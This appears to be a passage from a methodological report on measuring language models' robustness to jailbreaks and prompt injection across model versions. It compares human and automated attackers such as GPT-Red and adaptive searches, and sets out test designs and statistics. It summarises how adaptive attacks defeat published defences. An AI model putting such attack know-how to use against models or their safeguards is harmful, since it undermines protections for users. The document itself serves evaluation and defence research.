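The two columns use different scenarios and count different things, so their percentages aren't comparable, but they rank the three versions in exactly opposite order. GPT-Red had slightly less success against Luna than against Sol, while the human attacks were more than twice as likely to succeed against Luna. A developer choosing the safest version by its GPT-Red score would have picked the one that did worst against people's attacks. Perhaps training against GPT-Red brought all three versions to a similar level against its kind of attack but left larger differences against other kinds.

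Astra's improvement is also smaller on human attacks, but still clear. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of a break within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent, the rate per attempt would have fallen about 3.5-fold, compared with 18-fold against GPT-Red. Some of the improvement on human attacks may come from added safeguards, which were switched on in the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested.

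### 84% of scenarios against 13%

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people. It copied scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. The scenarios and the attackers' goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

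The 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios the crowd broke. The crowd broke even Claude Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios, so it very likely broke GPT-5.1 in more than 13%. GPT-Red could also test and revise its attacks on the target before submitting one. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query the target. The comparison therefore doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with people given the same number of tries.

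GPT-Red's 84% success rate on GPT-5.1 also can't be compared directly with its 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the first is per scenario and the second is per try. If tries were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance of success on each would break 85% of scenarios within 50 tries. The two models almost certainly differ in robustness, but these numbers alone can't establish that.

Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't always better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it missed. This test didn't require anyone to invent a scenario.

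### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Unlike a stored set of attacks, a frozen attacker can change its approach when a target resists. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed the effect of adapting in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences originally had near-zero reported attack success rates, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

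One defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so the results include a comparison of the model before and after that training.

| Attack | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, success rate | 35% | 5% |
| Automated adaptive search, success rate | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to the first success, where there was one | 14 | 37 |

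The gain looks large when measured with the fixed template and almost nonexistent when measured by the adaptive search's success rate. Nasr and colleagues conclude that MetaSecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That is a little harsh, because the search needed about 2.6 times as many queries, a bigger increase in effort than Redwood's doubling of the time per break. Still, 37 queries is very little work for a machine.

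Fixed attacks can also fail to distinguish one target from another. The same template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without added defences, but the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported scores between 0.998 and 1.000 on known prompt injections for every model from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even an adaptive machine attacker may need information about the defence it is attacking. Against a defence called MELON, on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it. A frozen attacker with no information about a new defence could therefore make that defence look stronger than it would be against someone who had read the developer's paper.

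Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants broke every challenge. On the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the automated search, people together broke all of them and the search broke 69%. This comparison counts the whole crowd as one attacker, while the search had a single run of up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Whether people or the search did better depends mostly on whether people are counted as a crowd or individually.

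The contest's success rates per submission, however, are a good reason to use a constant attacker. For one scenario, Nasr and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust. People succeeded with 28.8% of submissions against the undefended model and 43.7% against the defended one. The defence probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Participants may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version, or resubmitted successful ones in shorter form, since the contest rewarded brevity. An automated attacker that starts from scratch on each target avoids both problems.

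### When real attackers improve and the yardstick doesn't

A constant attacker gradually stops resembling real ones. Panfilov and colleagues, whose study of more than 600 attacker–target pairs supported the a − r equation, found that an attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its general ability. When a more capable model becomes freely available, real attackers can use it, while the constant attacker stays the same. A developer could therefore report steady progress against GPT-Red for two years and still face more breaks in practice.

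A constant attacker is meant to isolate the change in the model, but measuring today's risk requires today's attackers. In practice, a fixed attacker also eventually becomes too weak to distinguish good models from better ones, and at 0.21%, GPT-Red is close to that point. A developer who replaces it should run the old and new attackers on at least one common model so that their results can be compared.

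Panfilov and colleagues make a forecast about attackers whose ability stays fixed, including people. They measure ability by the logit of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. For the median target, the fitted line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (attacker's ability − target's ability) − 0.79

An attacker succeeds here if their best attack method breaks the target at least once in up to 25 tries. Panfilov and colleagues assign a human red-teamer a score of 89.8%. The formula predicts that this person would succeed 31% of the time against a target with the same score, 11% against one at 95%, and 2% against one at 98%.

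Such a fall should count as a robustness gain in the sense used so far, because the same attacker would find the newer model harder to break. But it would not show that safety training had worked. In this forecast, success falls because targets become more capable in general, so a developer who had learned nothing new about safety could see the same improvement. The gain would also disappear if attackers always used a model as capable as the target, because the formula then predicts a constant success rate of 31%.

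It is a weak forecast about people because the study had no human attackers and the score of 89.8% is an assumption. The four automated methods imitate some human tactics, but Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and use what they discover on one goal when they attack the next. The line also comes from comparing different models, and it leaves out the early Llama models that didn't fit the trend.

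GPT-Red is a further reason for doubt. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 and included general training to preserve its other abilities, so the two models would probably score similarly on a knowledge test. Yet GPT-Red succeeds in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 does when both have the same access to the target. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that specialised training might produce attackers that their framework couldn't predict. If training can separate attacking skill from general ability in a model, practice and better tools may do the same for people.

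### Where new human attackers are still needed

Running a frozen machine attacker against an old and a new model at a stated budget can settle whether the new one resists that attacker better. The result is good evidence of robustness in general only if neither model was trained on attacks from that attacker or its close relatives, and the attacker wasn't trained against only one of the models. GPT-Red fails both conditions for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An attacker built by another organisation would be a better choice, provided the model's developer didn't repeatedly use its scores to choose between training runs, which would slowly fit the model to that attacker too.

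Machine attackers are cheap enough to run many times on every old model, which is rarely practical with people. They are less suited to finding kinds of weakness that no existing attacker looks for. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red received the scenario, the goal and the place to put its attack. People who had contributed nothing to the training data could look for other ways to attack, and would be harder for the developer to prepare against. Luna would have looked like the most robust version of GPT-5.6 if OpenAI's figures had not included attacks written by people.

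## Which designs separate model change from attacker change

Developers still need human attackers, so they need ways to avoid mistaking changes in those attackers for changes in the model. The table compares nine tests on this point.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied along with the model | Attacker changes removed | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Task and checking of breaks | Practice, turnover, pay, limit on tries; source texts in round three | None | Crowd workers fooled the later models less often than the first |
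| Hate-speech rounds | Stored attacks, in the replay | Annotators, practice and instructions, in the live rounds | All in the replay, none in the live rounds | The third detector resists later attacks better than the second |
| Llama 2 | Unit of effort (the person-hour) | Probably attackers, methods and pace | None | Later attackers found violations more slowly |
| UK AI Security Institute's two systems | Testing team and, roughly, the standard for a break | Six months of experience; a public attack was ready for the older system | Probably some turnover | The newer system took this team much longer to break |
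| Twenty-round experiment | Task, dates, number of examples; the model in one arm | Workers, who differed between the arms | Drift common to both arms | Retraining made the model harder to fool, by an uncertain amount |
| Redwood's injury classifiers | Contractors, dates, tools, hours | Nothing systematic | Turnover, average practice, most expectations | The final classifier took these contractors twice as long to break |
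| OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini test | Workforce, campaign, bonus pot | Tries per assignment | Turnover | Training made the model roughly three to five times harder for this workforce to break |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Crowd, weeks and hidden names, for most models | Who attacked which model, and how often | Turnover and practice between rounds | Large gaps between models are real; small ones may not be |
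| GPT-Red | Attacker's weights, scenarios | How much each model had trained on its attacks | Turnover, fatigue, practice between tests | Newer models resist this attacker better |

Timing explains most of the differences in the last column. In the first four tests, people attacked the old model first and the new one months later, so apart from the hate-speech replay, each result describes one group's success against one model. In the next four, people attacked all or nearly all of the models over the same period, so those results support claims about the models themselves.

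### Fixed budgets and fixed populations

A fixed-budget design allots the same number of attack hours, tries or dollars to every model version, so a model can't look robust just because it was attacked less. But the design doesn't control for attackers' skill, so it isolates the model's change only if the same effort would be equally effective against the same model in every round.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as a measurement problem, contrasts two ways of organising the work. Fifty people could spend an hour each on many kinds of attack, or five experts could spend ten hours each on a single kind. Both plans take 50 hours, but the first covers more kinds of attack and the second finds harder ones. A developer who used one plan on the old model and the other on the new one would therefore learn little about the effect of retraining, even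 though the hours were equal. Dollars are an even less stable measure of attacker effort than hours, because a new tool can double the number of attacks that a dollar buys.

A fixed-population design keeps the same people throughout, or draws a new random sample from one population each time. Keeping the same people rules out turnover as long as nobody quits, but they keep learning. A developer can reduce this problem by having them practise on an unrelated model until their success rate levels off. They then make most of the easy gains in general skill before the test begins, though they will still learn the particular weaknesses of the model they attack.

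New samples of attackers have no practice from earlier rounds, but the population they come from can still change. By round two, a typical recruit may have read about a jailbreak in the news or may use a better chatbot to write attacks. Samples also differ by chance. If individual success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average rates of two random samples of 50 people will often differ by several points, and by more than eight about one time in twenty. Having each person make more tries does not reduce this variation.

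### Held-out attackers

Tests with returning attackers measure how well a new model resists people who practised on its predecessor and whose habits may be in its training data. To measure whether its robustness extends to people the developer has learned nothing from, which is closer to conditions after release, the test needs held-out attackers. GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses in training, is a returning attacker in this sense.

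Adversarial NLI had held-out writers from the start. Nie and colleagues used the examples of certain "exclusive" workers only in the test sets. They called the difference between the exclusive examples and the whole test set negligible, but their accuracy figures for RoBERTa suggest it was larger than that.

| RoBERTa's training data | Whole test set | Exclusive writers only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 32.8% | 33.7% |
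| Existing datasets and round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| Existing datasets and rounds 1–2 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| Existing datasets and rounds 1–3 | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Gain from first row to last, in points | 20.9 | 16.0 |

Before training on any of the rounds, the model scored slightly higher on the exclusive writers, whose examples it never trained on, than on the whole test set. After training on all three rounds, it scored four points lower on them, so almost a quarter of its gain did not carry over to these writers. BERT and XLNet, two other language models trained on the same data, scored 5.1 and 3.1 points lower on the exclusive writers. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers is larger than these differences, because the whole test set includes the exclusive examples.

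The shortfall can't be due to the exclusive writers contributing more to some rounds than to others. RoBERTa gained 19.8 to 24.7 points on each round's own test set, so any mix of rounds should have produced a gain of at least 19.8 points. However, these results come from stored examples, and nobody asked the exclusive writers to attack the final model.

The size of this effect varies widely between datasets. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* tested it by training a model without the examples from a group of five occasional writers, then comparing the model's accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. The test was repeated with five groups for each of three datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for every group. On CommonsenseQA, the results ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 6.5, and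 on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, from a fall of 4.6 to a rise of 2.5.

OpenBookQA has about 5,500 examples by 84 writers, and MNLI has over 400,000 examples by 380 writers. A red-teaming campaign with a few dozen attackers who each write many attacks looks more like OpenBookQA, so its developer should expect a model to learn the attackers' habits.

A model may do badly against new people because their attacks are harder or only because they are unfamiliar. To distinguish the two, the same researchers moved 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training data, kept the total amount of training data constant, and tested the model on the rest. If the examples were just hard, this should have made little difference. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI.

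After a test with held-out attackers, a developer could retrain a spare copy of the model on a tenth of their attacks. If most of the remaining attacks then fail, the attackers probably succeeded because their methods were unfamiliar to the model, rather than because they were unusually skilled.

One held-out attacker is not enough to separate model change from attacker change. When researchers held out the most productive OpenBookQA writers one at a time, accuracy ranged from 13.5 points lower than on a random split to 8.2 points higher, partly because some people write easier questions than others. Even a large held-out group may be weaker or stronger than the original attackers, so it should attack both the old model and the new one.

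### Frozen arms and crossovers

Including a group that attacks a frozen model lets researchers remove any attacker drift it shares with the group attacking the retrained model. This fails if different kinds of people quit the two groups or if the groups learn different things, and both could have happened in the twenty-round experiment.

Everything around the old model has to stay frozen too, including its system prompt, its filters and the judge that counts breaks. The old-model arm can be small. If it has a fifth of the attackers, the margin of error for the difference between the arms is only 25% wider than with an even split, so most attackers can work on the model the developer wants to test.

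In a random crossover, each attacker faces both models in an order decided by chance. Suppose the new model is harder to break by g on the logit scale, and practice makes people better by s in the second half of the test. Then

fall in logit from old to new model, old model first = g − s

fall in logit from old to new model, new model first = g + s

The average of the two groups' falls is g, and half of the difference between them is s, so the design measures the effect of practice as well as removing it. If g is 1 and s is 0.3, the falls are 0.7 and 1.3.

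This works only if practice on each model helps equally with the other. If people carry 0.5 over from the new model to the old one but only 0.1 the other way, the average is g + 0.2 instead of g. Redwood's contractors probably had an advantage of this kind against the baseline classifier. Comparing only the first halves avoids the problem, since nobody has attacked the other model yet, but it discards half the tries and compares different people.

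The length of each turn affects what a crossover measures. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a whole day on one classifier gave contractors the chance to learn tricks specific to it. Ten-minute turns would have shown how well each classifier resists attackers who are new to it.

### Replay sets

Replaying the same stored attacks on both models removes live attackers from the comparison. The comparison is fair only if neither model has trained on the attacks and nobody wrote them against just one model. The old model also needs a rerun, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks from their contest failed when repeated on the same model.

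Even a fair replay set becomes less useful as models improve. *Application* describes a remedy from educational testing, a bank of attacks of known strength. The chance that a model resists an attack is

P(resist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × (r − b)))

where r is the model's robustness, b the strength of the attack, and d how sharply the attack separates robust models from weak ones. This is called an item response model, because test designers use it to describe how students respond to exam questions.

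Suppose two models have robustness 3 and 4, and d is 1. Against attacks of strength 0, they resist 95% and 98% of the time, a gap that is easy to miss. Against attacks of strength 3.5, they resist 38% and 62% of the time. Once developers know the attacks' strengths, they can pick attacks close in strength to a new model's robustness and score the model without re-estimating the whole bank.

This design works only if the stored attacks keep the same strength. Training a model on a stored attack makes the attack weaker against that model and perhaps against no other, so the model's results on the bank of attacks would overstate its general robustness.

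### A plan with four cells

A developer can combine these designs in a single test, with two groups attacking at the same time. The returning attackers took part in the previous round, and their attacks went into the training data. The newcomers come from the same source, on the same terms, and have contributed nothing to training. Everyone attacks both models in random order. The success rates below are invented.

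| | Old model | New model | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 40% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Returning attackers | 62% | 25% | 1.59 |
| Returning attackers' lead, in logits | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

The model effect, or how much harder the new model is to break, is 0.98 for newcomers and 1.59 for returning attackers, with an average of 1.28. The experience effect, or the returning attackers' lead over newcomers, is 0.90 on the old model and 0.29 on the new one, with an average of 0.59. The interaction is 0.61, which is both the difference between the two model effects and the difference between the two leads.

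0.29 of the returning attackers' advantage still works against the new model, and the other 0.61 worked only on the old one. The returning attackers may have known weaknesses that retraining fixed, or the new model may have learned their habits from the training data. To distinguish these explanations, the developer could randomly choose half of the returning attackers before retraining and leave their attacks out of the training data. If that half keeps more of its lead on the new model than the other half does, the model has learned the other half's habits.

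An ordinary comparison between rounds would have understated the gain in robustness. Suppose the returning attackers succeeded 40% of the time in their first round, as the newcomers do now. Comparing that with their 25% on the new model gives a gain of 0.69, whereas the newcomers' figure is 0.98. The difference of 0.29 is the general skill that the returning attackers gained between rounds.

The returning attackers' lead may not come entirely from practice, because people who do badly are more likely to quit. First-round records help estimate how much of the lead existed before they practised. If the returning attackers had succeeded 45% of the time in round one, when everyone averaged 40%, that would account for about 0.2 of their lead in log-odds. The model effects don't have this problem, because the same people attack both models within each row.

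For a release decision, the newcomers' 20% is the better estimate of how often attacks will succeed when people first try the new model. The returning attackers' 25% is a better estimate of how often persistent people will succeed later, though it is probably still too low.

### How many attackers a test needs

Margins of error are too narrow when they are calculated as if every try were independent, as they were in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The shortfall depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of one person's tries. If half of the attackers succeed on 10% of their tries and the other half on 50%, ρ is about 0.19.

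When each attacker makes m tries, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall success rate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 50 attackers make 20 tries each, and the correlation between tries by the same attacker is 0.2. The variance of the measured success rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be if all the tries were independent, so the 1,000 tries carry as much information as about 208 independent ones. At a success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error grows from ±2.8 percentage points to ±6.2.

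| Attackers | Tries each | Total tries | Design effect | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 40.8 | 245 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Collecting ten times as many tries from the same 50 people adds almost no information. At this correlation, those people can never supply more than the equivalent of 250 independent tries. Recruiting more people helps far more, but a thousand people with one try each would show only what beginners do first.

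Precision falls much further when attackers contribute unevenly. About 50 workers produced most of the nearly 39,000 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between the outcomes of attacks by the same worker, the overall success rate would be about as precise as one from fewer than 400 independent attacks.

Clustering adds less uncertainty when the same people attack both models, because a strong attacker raises both success rates. With 20 tries per person on each model and success rates of around 30%, the margin for the difference is ±8.8 points if 50 people attack the old model and 50 others attack the new one. If one group of 50 attacks both, the margin can be as small as ±3.6 points, provided each person is ahead of or behind the average by the same amount on both models. If the correlation between people's differences from the average on the two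 models is only 0.5, the margin is ±6.7 points.

In the four-cell plan, the interaction is harder to measure than the average model effect. With 50 people in each group, the best-case margins would be about ±5.1 points for the interaction and ±2.5 for the average effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many attackers. The invented interaction of 17 points is large enough to detect, but one of five points would be easy to miss.

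An analyst can get a more realistic margin of error from existing data by resampling whole attackers rather than single tries. The analyst draws attackers at random, with repeats allowed, recomputes the result from all their tries, and does this a few thousand times to see how much the result varies.

### Rating attackers and models together

Public contests rarely test every attacker against every model, because people choose their targets and stop when they like. A joint rating uses the matches that took place to estimate each attacker's skill and each model's robustness at the same time.

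LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) announced a working example, a public site where thousands of players tried to make language models say a given "bad word". The site treats each game as a match between a player and a combination of a model and a prompt containing the target phrase. Its formula can be written as

logit(P(player wins)) = player − model − prompt

This is the a − r equation with robustness split into two parts, which reduces the number of ratings to estimate. Twenty models and 100 prompts need only 120 ratings, instead of one for each of the 2,000 combinations. The ratings describe resistance in this game, which isn't the same as safety. LMSYS says that easily persuaded models aren't worse, only more controllable.

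Joint ratings can't link two rounds that have neither attackers nor models in common, though the software may still produce numbers. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) adds a penalty on large ratings, partly because the data alone may not determine a unique answer. Suppose 50 people succeed half of the time against the old model, and 50 different people succeed 27% of the time against the new one. The data show only that skill minus robustness fell by 1. With a slight penalty on squared ratings, the software raises the new model's rating by 0.98 and lowers each new attacker's by 0.02, because changing one rating adds less to the penalty than changing 50. The penalty therefore produces what looks like a measured robustness gain of nearly 1.

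Attackers who take part in both rounds link the two rounds, but imperfectly. If the formula gives each person one fixed rating, it counts any skill they gain through practice as a weakness in the new model. Giving them a separate rating for each round avoids this error but removes the link.

An anchor is an unchanged model that attackers face in every round. Like a frozen arm, it separates model change from attacker change. If attackers in round two succeed 62% of the time against the anchor and 40% against the new model, the new model is 0.90 logits harder to break than the anchor, whatever the attackers' skill was in round one.

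An anchor can also become less reliable over time if attackers share a trick that works only on it. Its results will then exaggerate the attackers' skill and therefore the new model's gain. Two or three anchors from different developers would help to reveal this, because they would give different estimates of how much the attackers had improved.

An anchor also has to be the same model every time. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models by their play in ten games, sets the lowest-rated model in each game to 0. This works within one table, but if the next edition's weakest model were 200 points stronger, every other model's rating would drop by 200 even if it played just as well as before.

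Developers also have to decide how quickly ratings may change. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the Elo system assumes players' performance changes over time, so it gives recent games more weight. RedTeam Arena updates its ratings this way after every match. When a player wins, the player's rating rises and the ratings of the model and the prompt fall, so an unchanged model's rating falls if all players improve.

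Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that ratings updated match by match adapt to change but never converge, whereas ratings fitted to all the data at once converge to the true values only if those values stay constant. Red-teaming needs to combine the two approaches, with one fixed rating per model version and a separate rating for each attacker in each round.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena would be a good place to try this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six editions of the contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Entering the same open-weight model in every edition would give them a common point of comparison, and no company could withdraw or quietly update that model, as can happen with one available only through its developer's servers.

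### What a published comparison has to state

Readers can check a claimed robustness gain only if they know who attacked which version, and when. For each version, a developer should state:

- how many people attacked it, how many of them were returning, how the developer recruited and paid them, and what instructions and tools they had;
- whose attacks, human or machine, went into its training data;
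- how attackers came to face that version, in what order, whether they knew which one it was, and whether they could switch or give up;
- the dates, the exact model, and any system prompt or filters around it;
- how many tries each person made, with a margin of error that allows for clustering.

The measured break rate depends on what counts as a try. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, but participants submitted only 67,634 of them for judging. The same 8,648 breaks are 3.2% of the attempts or 12.8% of the submissions. The scoring of abandoned tries also matters. LMSYS's description of its ratings groups forfeits with the player's wins. This is probably a slip, but taken literally, it would lower a model's rating whenever a player gave up.

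The definition of a break needs equal care. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target system and checking that supposedly harmful requests really are harmful. One published collection included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a retrained model that answered more such requests would wrongly look less safe.

The developer should also report how often each version refuses harmless requests, as Guo and colleagues did for GPT-5-Mini. The model scored 0.91 before training and 0.90 after on an outside test of needless refusals, so a general increase in refusals is unlikely to explain its gain. However, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

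The most useful thing to publish is a log with one row per attempt. Each row would give an anonymous code for the attacker, the model version, the time and the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't repair a bad comparison afterwards without records this detailed. The log would let readers separate newcomers from returning attackers and calculate the margins themselves. It can omit the text of the attacks, so publishing it would not help anyone break the model.
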